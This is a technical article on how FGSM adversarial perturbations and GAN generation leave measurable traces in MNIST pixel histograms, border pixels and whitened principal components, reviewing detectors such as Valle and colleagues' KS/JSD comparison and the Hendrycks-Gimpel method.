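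One perturbed image is enough for this estimate, because about 320 of its 784 pixels have the same faint grey value. That is roughly twice the number of pixels that contain ink in an average clean digit.

The smaller peak near 1 − ε is a check, because the positions of the two peaks should add up to 1. It is less precise because the clean peak near 1 is already spread out, while every background pixel starts at exactly 0. If ε is above 0.5, the peaks swap places. With ε = 0.6, the raised background is at 0.6 and the lowered white pixels are at 0.4. Their heights still differ, because there are far more background pixels than white ones. At ε = 0.5 the two peaks coincide, and a raised black pixel has the same value as a lowered white one.

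The height of the peak at ε also shows what fraction of the background pixels the attack raised. If the peak holds 36% of all pixels and the background originally made up 81%, then FGSM raised 44% of the background.

Pooling the pixels of many images gives a histogram with a sharp peak only if the attacker used the same step size ε for all of them. Roos used a different ε for each digit, so a pooled histogram of his digits would have a broad hump instead. Each digit's own histogram would still have a sharp peak, so a detector should process such images one at a time.

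### Pixels with zero gradient

Many networks contain units that output 0 whenever their weighted sum is negative. If every unit through which a pixel could affect the loss is in that state, a small change to the pixel doesn't change the loss, so the pixel's gradient is exactly 0. The gradient can also be 0 for every pixel in an image if the classifier gives the correct digit a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds all the gradients to 0. FGSM then returns the clean image.

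Small but nonzero gradients do not have this effect, because FGSM uses only their signs. Xu and colleagues describe a type of defence called gradient masking, which trains a network to have near-zero gradients, but FGSM still moves the pixels by the full ε.

Background pixels with zero gradient form a separate peak in the histogram only when the image is not clipped. Suppose 10% of the background pixels have zero gradient and the rest divide evenly between up and down. Without clipping, 8.1% of all pixels stay at 0, and about 36.5% move to each of −0.25 and 0.25. With clipping, the peak at 0.25 still holds about 36.5%, but the pixels at −0.25 return to 0 and mix with those that never moved.

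After clipping, background pixels with zero gradient look the same in the histogram as those FGSM pushed down. FGSM raised an estimated 44% to 46% of the background pixels in Xu and colleagues' digits. That share could be below half because FGSM pushed background pixels down more often than up, because some had zero gradient, or both.

### When ε refers to rescaled inputs

A step of 0.25 moves the peaks by 0.25 only if the attacker applies it to intensities between 0 and 1. Many programs rescale the pixels before passing them to the network. If black and white are *R* apart after rescaling, a step of ε on the rescaled pixels changes the original intensity by ε/*R*.

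Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, found no standard way of rescaling pixels and listed three used for photograph classifiers. The table adds plain division by 255 and the standardisation in Inkawhich's MNIST tutorial. In each row, *i* is the grey level from 0 to 255, and the program adds a step of 0.25 to the rescaled pixels.

| Rescaled input | Change in intensity | Change in grey levels | Position of the raised background after rounding |
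|---|---|---|---|
| *i*/255 | 0.25 | 63.75 | level 64 |
| *i*/255 − 0.5 | 0.25 | 63.75 | level 64 |
| 2*i*/255 − 1 | 0.125 | 31.9 | level 32 |
| (*i*/255 − 0.1307)/0.3081 | 0.077 | 19.6 | level 20 |
| *i* − mean | 0.001 | 0.25 | level 0 (no new peak) |

On standardised inputs, a step of ε = 0.25 moves the peaks to 0.077 and 0.923 instead of 0.25 and 0.75. Moving them to 0.25 and 0.75 would require a step of 0.25/0.3081, or about 0.81, on the standardised scale. The attack is also much weaker than one with the same ε on unstandardised inputs. Judging by Inkawhich's results, a step of 0.077 in intensity would leave accuracy above 90%.

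How many pixel levels a step of 0.007 covers also depends on the input scale. Goodfellow and colleagues matched this step to the smallest difference between pixel values in an 8-bit photograph, which is 1/255, or 0.0039, on a 0 to 1 scale. Their network's input scale must therefore have been nearly twice as wide, perhaps running from −1 to 1.

Clipping must also use the right scale. On standardised inputs, black is −0.42 and white is 2.82. A program that mistakenly clips these inputs to the range from 0 to 1 raises the whole background to 0 and lowers every white pixel to 1, which correspond to intensities of 0.13 and 0.44. The peaks would be at these intensities for any ε below 0.42, so they could be used to detect the programming error but not to measure the step.

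### Rounding to 256 grey levels

*Walking on the Edge* (2019) defines an image with *L* grey levels as one whose values are multiples of 1/(*L* − 1), which is 1/255 for MNIST. A step of 0.25 is 63.75 levels, so it moves pixels off these values unless clipping sets them to 0 or 1.

The fractional part of a pixel's new level shows which way it moved. A grey pixel at level 128 that goes up reaches 191.75, and a white pixel at 255 that goes down reaches 191.25. Both are close to 0.75 on the 0-to-1 intensity scale, but unless clipping changes them, all raised pixels end in .75 and all lowered ones in .25, so anyone with the unrounded values can undo the step. With ε = 0.3, or 76.5 levels, both directions leave a fraction of .5, which shows that the pixel moved but not in which direction. These checks need a small tolerance because rescaling the pixels and converting them back can introduce tiny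 errors.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) noted in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* that the simplest defence would be to check whether the pixels are whole grey levels, and that this would stop most published attacks. Of the 25 papers they examined from two computer-vision conferences, 88% proposed attacks that output an array of real numbers rather than a digital image.

Bonnet and colleagues argued that attacks producing fractional pixel levels are unrealistic, because an attacker outside the laboratory has to submit an image file, and the usual formats store only whole levels. The organisers of a 2017 competition had assumed that an attacker could feed chosen floating-point numbers straight into the classifier. Bonnet and colleagues replied that an attacker with that much access would have no reason to keep the numbers between 0 and 1. Checking for fractional levels may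 therefore work well on FGSM digits in a research dataset, but it fails once the attacker saves the image in one of the usual formats.

The shifted peaks remain after the image is saved. As Bonnet and colleagues point out, the clean pixels are already whole levels, so rounding the altered pixel gives the same result as rounding the step. A step of 63.75 levels becomes 64, and the peaks end up at levels 64 and 191, or 0.251 and 0.749. If the background peak of a saved image is at level 64, ε was between 63.5 and 64.5 levels, or between 0.249 and 0.253. Some programs drop the fraction instead of rounding, which puts the peaks at levels 63 and 191. Their sum is then 254 instead of 255, which can show that the fraction was dropped. The largest change of 0.302 in Xu and colleagues' digits may also come from rounding, since a step of 0.3 is 76.5 levels and 77/255 is 0.302.

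Rounding matters much more when the step is small. Bonnet and colleagues showed that rounding removes the FGSM perturbation if ε is less than half a grey level, and enlarges the step to a full level if ε is between a half and one. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, rounding changes the size of the step by only 0.4%.

Bu and colleagues measured how converting pixel values to whole levels affects the attack. FGSM with ε = 0.3 fooled a small MNIST network on 98.61% of 10,000 digits before conversion and on 98.58% afterwards, a difference of three digits. The difference disappeared when they changed ε to 76/255, a whole number of levels.

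Conversion does far more harm to attacks that search for the smallest possible change. In the same study, it cut the success rate of a Carlini-Wagner attack on photographs from 100% to 10%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) proposes repairing such attacks by rounding to the nearest level and then adjusting one pixel at a time until the attack works again.

Later methods choose how to round each pixel. Bonnet and colleagues used the gradient to decide whether to round up or down, weighing the size of the change against its effect on the classifier. For an MNIST digit with ε = 0.25, the raised background could then be at level 63 or 64. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) extends the choice to more levels on either side of the unrounded change. With four options per pixel, the raised background could occupy levels 62 to 65. The peak would be lower and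 slightly wider, but still more than 60 levels away from black.

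## Pixel statistics of real, generated and FGSM digits

Valle and colleagues measured the shifted peaks on actual FGSM digits, but their main subject was the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two competing neural networks, a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. If training goes well, the generator's images end up looking real. Valle and colleagues suspected that pixel values would still distinguish them from real images.

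### Five sets of images

They took the MNIST training digits as their reference, scaled the intensities to run from 0 to 1, and compared five sets of 10,000 images with it:

- the MNIST test digits, which are real
- digits from LSGAN, a GAN whose training minimises a squared error
- digits from IWGAN, a GAN whose training minimises an estimate of the distance between the real and generated distributions
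- FGSM digits
- random noise, in which each pixel is 1 with probability 0.13 and otherwise 0 (a Bernoulli distribution).

The probability of 0.13 is the mean intensity of the training digits, so the noise matches their average intensity but not the arrangement of their pixels. Both GANs had the same convolutional design, and the researchers trained each until its loss levelled off and its digits looked similar to real ones. IWGAN's digits looked better than LSGAN's.

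### Two ways to compare histograms

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares cumulative shares. For any value *v*, let *F*(*v*) be the share of real pixels at or below *v*, and *G*(*v*) the same share for the other set. KS is the largest gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{KS} = \max_v |F(v) - G(v)|$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two histograms bin by bin. If bin *b* holds a share $p_b$ of the real pixels and $q_b$ of the others, and $m_b$ is the average of the two shares, then

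$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b p_b \ln\frac{p_b}{m_b} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b q_b \ln\frac{q_b}{m_b}$$

where an empty bin adds nothing to its sum. JSD is 0 for identical histograms and ln 2, or about 0.693, for histograms that have no occupied bin in common. The distance between the bins makes no difference.

Suppose eight of ten real pixels are at 0 and two are at 1, and the histogram's bins are 0.01 wide. The table compares these ten pixels with three other sets of ten.

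| Set | Pixel values | KS | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | eight at 0.004, two at 0.996 | 0.8 | 0 |
| FGSM without clipping | four at −0.25, four at 0.25, one at 0.75, one at 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.693 |
| FGSM with clipping | four at 0, four at 0.25, one at 0.75, one at 1 | 0.4 | 0.216 |

No pixel in the first set is at or below 0, compared with 80% of the real ones, so KS is 0.8. JSD is 0 because 0.004 falls in the same bin as 0, and 0.996 in the same bin as 1. FGSM without clipping moves every pixel to a bin that is empty for real pixels, which gives the highest possible JSD. KS is only 0.4 because half of the black pixels decreased in value and are therefore still at or below 0.

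### What the measurements were

Valle and colleagues obtained these values:

| Set | KS | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST test digits | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
| LSGAN | 0.808 | 0.014 |
| IWGAN | 0.702 | 0.015 |
| FGSM | 0.419 | 0.582 |
| Random noise | 0.131 | 0.079 |

The real test digits are very close to the training digits by both measures, but the measures rank the other four sets in almost opposite orders. Of those four, the GAN digits are the furthest from real digits by KS but the closest by JSD. The noise is the closest by KS, and the FGSM digits are the furthest by JSD.

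The GAN digits resemble the near misses in the example. Valle and colleagues found that about 81% of real pixels are exactly 0, whereas the generated values approach 0 and 1 smoothly. LSGAN's KS of 0.808 is almost equal to that 81% share, so hardly any of its pixels can be at 0. IWGAN's KS is 0.702, which limits the gap at 0 to that size, so at least a tenth of its pixels must be at or below 0. Because the JSDs are low, most of the other background values must be close enough to 0 to fall in the same bin.

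FGSM has a high JSD because it shifts background pixels by a whole ε, far more than the width of any reasonable bin. The noise has a low KS distance because 87% of its pixels are black, close to the 81% in real digits. The largest gap between their cumulative distributions is just below 1. Nearly all real pixels lie below that point, since many stroke pixels are a level or two short of full white, but 13% of the noise pixels are fully white. Neither measure depends on where the pixels are, so images that look nothing like digits can score close to real ones. The histogram may help show how an image was made, but it is a poor guide to how realistic the image looks.

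### Why the p-values are no help

Valle and colleagues also listed a p-value for each KS statistic, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. The p-value was 0.0 for all five sets, including the real test digits.

This is because ten thousand MNIST images contain 7.84 million pixels. With that many independent observations in each sample, any KS statistic above about 0.0007 would be significant at the 5% level. The test digits have a KS of 0.0032, for which the standard formula gives a p-value of about 10⁻³⁴.

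The pixels are not independent. A pixel inside a stroke usually has ink on either side, and a thickly written digit has more ink throughout. SciPy's KS test assumes independent samples from a continuous distribution, and MNIST pixels meet neither condition. If each image counted as a single observation, the 5% threshold for the KS statistic would be about 0.019. The real test digits would then pass, and the other four sets would still fail by a wide margin. This correction is rough, but it agrees with the sizes of the statistics, which are more informative here than the p-values.

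### Did the researchers clip the FGSM images?

Valle and colleagues do not state ε, the network they attacked, or whether they clipped the images, but their two measurements show fairly clearly whether they clipped. The argument below, which is not in their paper, uses the same rough model of MNIST as before, with 81% of pixels black, 7% white and the rest grey.

Suppose that FGSM with ε = 0.25 moves half of the pixels at each value up and half down. Without clipping, 42% of all pixels drop below 0 (40.5% background and 1.5% dark grey). No real pixel is below 0, so KS is 0.42. With clipping, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is just below 0.25, where 84% of pixels in the real digits and 43.5% in the FGSM digits lie below that point, so KS is 0.405. The measured value of 0.419 is close to both, which supports the assumption that about half of the background moves each way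 but doesn't show whether the pixels were clipped. It doesn't determine ε either, because the unclipped model gives 0.41 for ε = 0.1 and 0.42 for ε = 0.3.

JSD separates the two cases. Without clipping, every background pixel moves from 0 to a value that is rare or impossible in real digits. When a share *s* of the pixels moves into practically empty bins and leaves its old bin empty, the divergence rises by *s* ln 2. The background alone therefore contributes 0.81 × 0.693 = 0.56. Including the ink pixels brings the predicted total to 0.62, somewhat above the measured 0.582. The prediction would be 0.58 if 2% of the background pixels had zero gradient and stayed at 0.

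With clipping, half of the background returns to 0 and the model's JSD is only 0.19. An upper limit on the JSD of clipped images can be calculated with less reliance on the model. Since 81% of real pixels are 0 and KS was 0.419, at least 39% of FGSM pixels were at or below 0. Clipping would make all of those exactly 0. Even if every other FGSM pixel had a value that no real pixel has, JSD could reach only about 0.31. The reported JSD is higher, so the FGSM images were almost certainly unclipped.

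These figures assume natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms would multiply every JSD by 1.44, which would put the limit for clipped images at 0.45, still too low, and the unclipped model at 0.90, far too high. The first author's later code also points to natural logarithms, since *Hands-On Generative Adversarial Networks with Keras* (Valle, 2019) computes JSD with a SciPy entropy function that uses them by default.

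Clipping was easy to leave out at the time. Papernot and colleagues described an attack library called CleverHans. Its MNIST tutorial, in a copy titled *This tutorial explains how to use CleverHans*, calls FGSM with ε = 0.3 and sets no limits on the pixel values. Valle and colleagues don't name their software, so this shows only that ordinary tools were likely to produce unclipped images.

For clipped digits, KS would stay near 0.4, but JSD would fall to about a third of the value Valle and colleagues measured. They also tested only one set of FGSM images and pooled all the pixels before comparing. They give no detection rate for single images and no false-positive rate, so their result shows that the histograms differ but not how well a detector would work.

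### Why GAN histograms are smooth

A generator usually ends in a function that keeps its output within a fixed range. The sigmoid function, for example, approaches 0 and 1 but mathematically never reaches them. Valle and colleagues first suspected that this explained the smooth approach to the two peaks, so they trained several GANs with other output functions and left the discriminator unchanged. These functions included a linear one, which has no limits, and a stretched version of tanh, which is shaped like the sigmoid. The generators only partly succeeded in producing images like MNIST digits, and their histograms had a single peak around 0, which was still smooth.

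They next suspected that grey pixels in the training data caused the smooth histograms. They set every training pixel above 0.5 to 1 and every other pixel to 0, so the real histogram had only two spikes. GANs trained on these black-and-white digits still generated digits with smooth histograms.

Their remaining explanation was the training method. Backpropagation needs a network whose output changes smoothly with its weights almost everywhere, and they conjectured that this requirement makes the learned distribution smooth too. They called this an informal analysis, but in their abstract they make a stronger claim, describing the result as a "universal signature" of GAN samples.

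The experiments count against the first two explanations, but the conjecture is probably too broad. Backpropagation also works with functions that have flat stretches. For example, a generator whose last layer uses units that output 0 whenever their weighted sum is negative could produce pixels at exactly 0. None of the output functions that Valle and colleagues describe has a flat stretch. A narrower explanation fits their results equally well. A generator that turns continuous random numbers into pixels through functions without flat stretches will seldom give the same value twice, so it cannot put 81% of its pixels at a single value.

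They pointed out that a generator could avoid the signature by choosing among the 256 grey levels directly. Saving the image may have a similar effect. A generated pixel at 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, so it becomes exactly 0 when rounded. The KS statistic would then fall by an amount that depends on how many background pixels were within half a level of 0. FGSM's shifted peaks remain after rounding.

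### Faint noise in the wrong places

Valle and colleagues also used a statistic that does depend on position, the spectral centroid, which in audio analysis marks the centre of a sound's frequencies. For each column of pixels in an image, they computed the average row number, weighting each row by its pixel's share of the column's total value. If a column's only ink is in row 5, its centroid is 5.

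Faint noise can move this average far. With the 28 rows numbered from 0 to 27, adding 0.01 to every pixel of that column moves the centroid from 5 to about 6.9, towards the middle of the image at 13.5, although the added values sum to only 0.28. In a column without ink, even weaker noise would put the centroid at 13.5, because there is nothing else to average.

In the random noise images, the mean centroid was usually near the centre row, as expected for pixels spread evenly over the image. The centroids of the GAN digits had a similar distribution, so Valle and colleagues concluded that generated digits contain noise across the whole image. This agrees with the high KS values, since a background that is never quite 0 amounts to faint noise across the image.

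The centroid is less meaningful for unclipped FGSM images, because a column of background pixels at +ε and −ε can sum to nearly zero, and dividing by so small a sum may put the average row far outside the image. With clipping, the raised pixels would pull the centroid towards the centre if FGSM raises about as many in the upper half of the column as in the lower half.

### Photographs, music and speech

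The same researchers applied their GAN tests to three other kinds of data, but made no FGSM versions of them. On CIFAR-10, IWGAN's generated images had a KS of 0.011 and a JSD of 0.214, compared with 0.006 and 0.00005 for real test photographs. This reverses the pattern on MNIST, where KS was high and JSD low.

The width of the bins may explain the reversal. A KS of 0.011 means the two cumulative distributions never differ by more than about one percentage point, so a large JSD can only come from differences between neighbouring bins. Pixels in real photographs take only 256 levels. If the bins were half a level wide, these pixels would leave every second bin empty, while a generator's unrounded values would fill them all. Two distributions that otherwise agreed would then have a JSD of 0.216, almost exactly the value in the paper. Valle and colleagues do not give the bin width, but if this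 explanation is right, saving the generated images as ordinary files, which rounds their pixel values, would remove the difference.

The music experiment used 389 Bach chorales, converted to grids of notes against time in which every cell is 0 or 1. IWGAN's output again approached the two values smoothly. Another test compared the transitions between combinations of notes with those in the training music. Real test music had 429 transitions that the training music lacked, the GAN's music had 5,029 and random noise had 58,284. This count depends on how the parts of a sample fit together, so rounding would not defeat the test.

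The speech data were sound intensities on a logarithmic scale, which vary continuously, so their distribution has no spikes. The gap between the real and generated distributions was much smaller for these data. Valle and colleagues added that an adversary could reduce the remaining KS statistic considerably by adjusting the fake samples. Counting pixel values therefore detects GAN samples most easily when the real data are concentrated at a few exact values, as in MNIST.

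### Generated images beyond MNIST

*Detecting GAN-generated Imagery using Color Cues* (2018) supports this reading, tracing a similar signature in photographs to the generator's design. Generators include normalisation steps that limit the range of their intensities, while the light in a natural scene has no such limit. Counting over-exposed pixels, those at the top of the range, separated generated images from camera images well. It worked less well on larger photographs with a generated face pasted in, where most of the pixels are genuine.

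GANs can also reproduce the histogram of their training images. *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks* (2022) trained them on simulated medical images, some with speckle, a grainy texture whose grey levels have a known distribution. The histograms of the generated and simulated images matched closely, as did the average relation between pixels at a given distance from each other. The distribution of grey levels in speckle is a smooth curve, so a generator doesn't need to produce any value exactly.

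Most forensic methods have therefore looked at relations between pixels, which give a generator more room for error than the histogram does. *Detecting GAN generated Fake Images using Co-occurrence Matrices* (2019) counted how often each pair of pixel values occurs together and trained a neural network on the counts. The method gave promising results even on images from GANs it had not been trained on. *On the use of Benford's law to detect GAN-generated images* (2020) broke images down into wave patterns and examined the first digits of the patterns' strengths. Under Benford's law, which holds for many natural collections of numbers, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. The detector used departures from that rule as features.

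These methods performed well, but *Are GAN generated images easy to detect?* (2021) questioned whether detection was as easy as their results suggested. New generators keep appearing, and people routinely compress and resize images before they reach a detector, which destroys much of the evidence. Exact pixel values are especially likely to change, because resizing mixes neighbouring pixels and most photographic compression alters nearly every value.

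Since then, diffusion models have become a leading way to generate images. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Diffusion Snap-Back Reconstruction* (2025) states that images from these models often lack obvious statistical irregularities. Its detector adds noise to an image, lets a diffusion model reconstruct it, and measures how the result changes as the noise gets stronger. Generated images tend to degrade smoothly, while photographs often change more abruptly.

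Generated images still have less obvious irregularities. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that diffusion images resemble natural ones in their broad shapes but differ increasingly at finer detail. *Structured Local Differential Modeling for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that generated images are too smooth and that their neighbouring pixels are less strongly related than those in photographs. *CHROMA* (2026) looks for unusual relations between the colour channels. All three compare pixels or channels with each other, so a plain count of intensities would miss what they measure.

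### Telling generated images from adversarial ones

In Valle and colleagues' data, the two measures together separate the three kinds of digit. Real digits are low on both, GAN digits have a high KS and a very low JSD, and FGSM digits have a moderate KS and a high JSD. This works for large sets of unrounded images. After rounding and clipping, the GAN digits might score close to the real ones, but the FGSM digits would still be distinguishable because of the peak at ε.

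A more general approach is to estimate how probable an image is. *PixelDefend* (2017) used a PixelCNN, a network that learns from clean images to predict each pixel from the ones before it, and multiplied the predicted probabilities to get a probability for the whole image. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images from FGSM and several other attacks, with changes of up to 8 grey levels, tended to be less probable than clean ones. The PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the network they targeted. But a low probability shows only that an image is unlike the training images, not whether an attacker altered a real image or a generator made a new one. A digit's pixel histogram can be more useful for telling these two cases apart.

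The two categories also overlap, because an attacker can apply FGSM to a generated image. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) attacked a network trained to tell Stable Diffusion images from natural ones. FGSM with ε = 0.01 cut its accuracy from 99.8% to 44.7%. The network still recognised 83% of the natural images but only about 7% of the generated ones. The second figure is inferred from the published precision, which implies that the two classes were about equal in size. An attacker could therefore use FGSM to pass off a generated image as a photograph.

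On a GAN digit, FGSM with clipping and ε = 0.25 would change a background pixel from 0.003 to either 0.253 or 0. The peak at ε would be slightly wider than on a real digit, by roughly the spread of the generator's background values. Rounding would narrow the peak again, and the saved image would show clear signs of FGSM but few of the GAN.

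## Border pixels and low-variance directions

FGSM also leaves faint grey in the corners and along the edges of the image, where real digits have no ink. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) point to a noisy border, roughly three to five pixels wide, in the perturbation that Goodfellow and colleagues printed for their classifier of 3s and 7s. The classifier's weights there are close to zero but not exactly zero, and FGSM takes a full step wherever the gradient is nonzero.

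### Weights that never train

In a fully connected first layer, every pixel has its own weight for every unit. Unit *j* computes $a_j = \sum_i W_{ji} x_i + b_j$, where $x_i$ is the value of pixel *i* and $b_j$ is a constant. Let $\delta_j$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $a_j$. The chain rule then gives two gradients:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial W_{ji}} = \delta_j x_i \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \delta_j W_{ji}$$

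Training uses the gradient on the left. If a pixel is 0 in every training image, this gradient is always 0, so the pixel's weights keep their random initial values. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* reports at least 65 such pixels in MNIST.

FGSM uses the gradient on the right, which does not contain the pixel's own value. Suppose an always-black pixel feeds three units through weights of 0.02, −0.03 and 0.01, and the corresponding values of $\delta_j$ are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. The input gradient is 0.010 − 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.005. Although this gradient is small, FGSM raises the pixel by the full ε. The direction of the change is arbitrary because it depends on random weights that training never changed.

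Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved a general version of this in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They considered a two-layer network whose training changes only the first layer, and data that never vary in ℓ of their *d* dimensions. If *k* of the network's *m* units are active, the gradient of the output within those ℓ dimensions probably has a length of at least

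$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With 65 of 784 pixels always black and half of the units active, this value is 0.14, and the bound holds with at least 98% probability.

Weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss, shrinks the untrained weights. Each training step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the training step size and λ is the penalty's strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, a weight of 0.02 falls to about 0.007 after 10,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues recommend weight decay to make networks more robust, since a change to the border then affects the output less. But all the weights of an always-black pixel shrink by the same factor, so for given values of $\delta_j$ the input gradient gets smaller without changing sign. FGSM therefore still moves the pixel by the full ε unless the weights become too small for the computer to represent.

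FGSM doesn't change pixels with zero gradient, so it should leave some border pixels clean when a classifier's border weights start at exactly 0. Galloway and colleagues trained such a classifier on 3s and 7s, setting its initial weights to the average 3 minus the average 7, which is exactly 0 wherever neither digit ever has ink. With ε = 0.25, the classifier misclassified 59% of FGSM digits, compared with 99% in the original experiment, although its error on clean digits was 4% instead of 1.6%.

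If a program standardises the pixels, as Inkawhich's does, black becomes −0.42 instead of 0, so the weights of an always-black pixel do train. Their gradient is −0.42 times that of the constant $b_j$, so the pixel acts as an extra constant. The weights of all such pixels receive the same updates, which may make the pixels' input gradients more likely to agree in sign.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) dispute that starting weights are the main reason for this weakness. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* argues that the trained weights keep growing during training, so the untrained ones matter less. It attributes the weakness instead to the gap between the number of pixels and the much smaller number of directions in which real images vary. To test this, the researchers added a constant grey border to MNIST digits and trained a convolutional network on them.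 Wider borders reduced the change needed to fool the network. A three-pixel border increases the image from 784 to 1,156 pixels.

The border in that experiment had an intensity of 0.5, so its weights received a training signal, unlike the weights of pixels at exactly 0. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about always-black pixels. The dispute matters little for the signature, because under either explanation a finite amount of training does not make the gradient exactly zero.

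### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer uses the same filter weights at every position in the image, so the weights that multiply a corner pixel also train on stroke pixels elsewhere. The proof in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2023) shows that a pixel's input gradient comes only from filter positions that cover it. A 3 by 3 filter covers an interior pixel from nine positions but a corner pixel from only one, unless the layer pads the image with zeros.

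In a blank area, a filter's weighted sum equals its constant. If every filter has a negative constant and the units output 0 for negative sums, blank pixels far enough from the ink have zero gradient and stay black. A single filter with a positive constant can be enough to give these pixels a nonzero gradient, whose sign depends on the later layers. The border signature is therefore less certain for convolutional networks than for fully connected ones.

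Adversarial training can remove the FGSM signature from the border. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that a convolutional MNIST network trained on adversarial examples used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter can act as a threshold, outputting 0 unless the pixel is bright enough. If all three work this way, a black pixel has no effect on the network, and plain FGSM would change neither the border nor the rest of the background.

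### Directions in which digits hardly vary

Always-black pixels are an extreme case of directions in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin (2016) showed in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that a linear classifier can give such a direction a large weight without losing accuracy. Suppose real images have a standard deviation of 0.001 along some direction, and the classifier gives it a weight of 5. The direction then typically changes the scores of clean images by only about 0.005, too little to matter, but a change of 0.25 along it moves the score by 1.25. Tanay and Griffin found that stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, limits this tilting of the decision boundary.

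Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues looked for such pixels in *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*. Their attack on classifiers of 3s and 8s was similar to FGSM, but it changed randomly chosen pixels and kept the changes that helped. On average, several pixels near the edge of the image changed a great deal, although they carry almost no information about the digit. They then removed the pixels that vary little, leaving 298, and retrained the classifiers. Error rates under attack stayed about the same. So changes to the border are a good sign of an attack but contribute little to its success, at least for these classifiers.

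### Principal components and whitening

A low-variance direction can combine several pixels. In one example, two neighbouring pixels inside a digit each have a standard deviation of 0.4, and their correlation is 0.9. Plotted against each other, their values form a narrow cloud along the diagonal. The standard deviation is 0.55 along the diagonal, where both pixels brighten or darken together, and only 0.13 across it, where one brightens as the other darkens.

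Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such directions for all 784 pixels at once. It subtracts the average image μ and finds the direction in which the images vary most, the first principal component. It then finds the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and continues until it has 784 components in order of decreasing variance. An image's coefficient for a component is its distance from the average image along that direction.

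Whitening divides each coefficient by its standard deviation over the training images. If $u_k$ is the *k*-th component, with length 1, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along it, the whitened coefficient of an image *x* is

$$z_k = \frac{u_k \cdot (x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}}$$

Every whitened coefficient with nonzero variance has a standard deviation of 1 over the training images. A value of 40 is therefore extreme for any of them, even if the change to the image is too faint to see.

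A border pixel that is 0 in 59,999 training images and 0.25 in the remaining one has a standard deviation of 0.25/√60,000, or about 0.00102. If this pixel forms a component by itself and FGSM raises it by 10 grey levels, or 0.039, its whitened coefficient rises by 0.039/0.00102, or about 38. For a central pixel that has a standard deviation of 0.4 and also forms its own component, the same step raises the coefficient by only about 0.1.

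### The Hendrycks-Gimpel detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) built a detector on this effect in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. For each MNIST digit, they computed the variance of the 700th to 784th whitened coefficients and flagged the image as adversarial if the variance was high. They did the same with CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, another set of small photographs, starting at later components because those images have more pixel values.

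Their FGSM step was 10/255, much smaller than the usual 0.25 for MNIST. They also tested an iterative attack with steps of 1/255. Both attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, and the researchers kept an altered image only if the classifier gave that class a probability above 50%.

| Dataset | First coefficient used | AUROC, FGSM | AUROC, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 700th | 100% | 100% |
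| CIFAR-10 | 2,500th | 100% | 92.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000th | 100% | 92.4% |

On all three datasets, every FGSM image had a variance more than ten standard deviations from the mean for clean images. On MNIST, the difference always exceeded 10 billion standard deviations.

Keeping only successful attacks may have left few MNIST digits to test. On Inkawhich's network, a step of 0.05 lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and making a classifier choose a particular wrong digit is harder than causing any error. But this selection probably doesn't explain the result, because FGSM changes border pixels whether or not it fools the classifier.

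### What the last components contain

Carlini and Wagner (2017) explained the MNIST result in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They altered the test digits with their own optimisation-based attack, which searches for the nearest image that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong digit. They then averaged the absolute value of each principal-component coefficient over the images. The averages for clean and adversarial digits agreed on the first components but differed substantially on the later ones, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had found.

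The last 74 components accounted for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training digits and were concentrated on border pixels, which are almost always 0 in clean digits but slightly above 0 in adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the detector relies on a peculiarity of MNIST, not an intrinsic property of adversarial examples.

The true variance along these 74 directions is almost certainly zero, and the reported share of 10⁻³⁰ is a rounding error. Even a pixel that was one grey level above black in just one of 60,000 images would have a variance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The 65 always-black pixels account for 65 of these directions. The other nine may come from pixels with ink only in test digits, or from rarely inked pixels that always vary together.

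These 74 directions also make up most of the 85 coefficients Hendrycks and Gimpel used. Whitening divides by a standard deviation that should be exactly zero, so the result depends on rounding error or on any small constant the program adds to avoid dividing by zero. With a variance share of 10⁻³⁰, the standard deviation would be at most about 10⁻¹⁴, and a step of 0.039 would give a whitened coefficient in the trillions. The figure of 10 billion standard deviations shows that the border changed, but it doesn't measure how unusual the image is.

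### Why the CIFAR-10 results differ

The photographs in CIFAR-10 have no blank border. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean CIFAR-10 images and images from their attack, and they judged the detector specific to MNIST. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 100% on CIFAR-10. Both results can be right because the attacks change the images by very different amounts.

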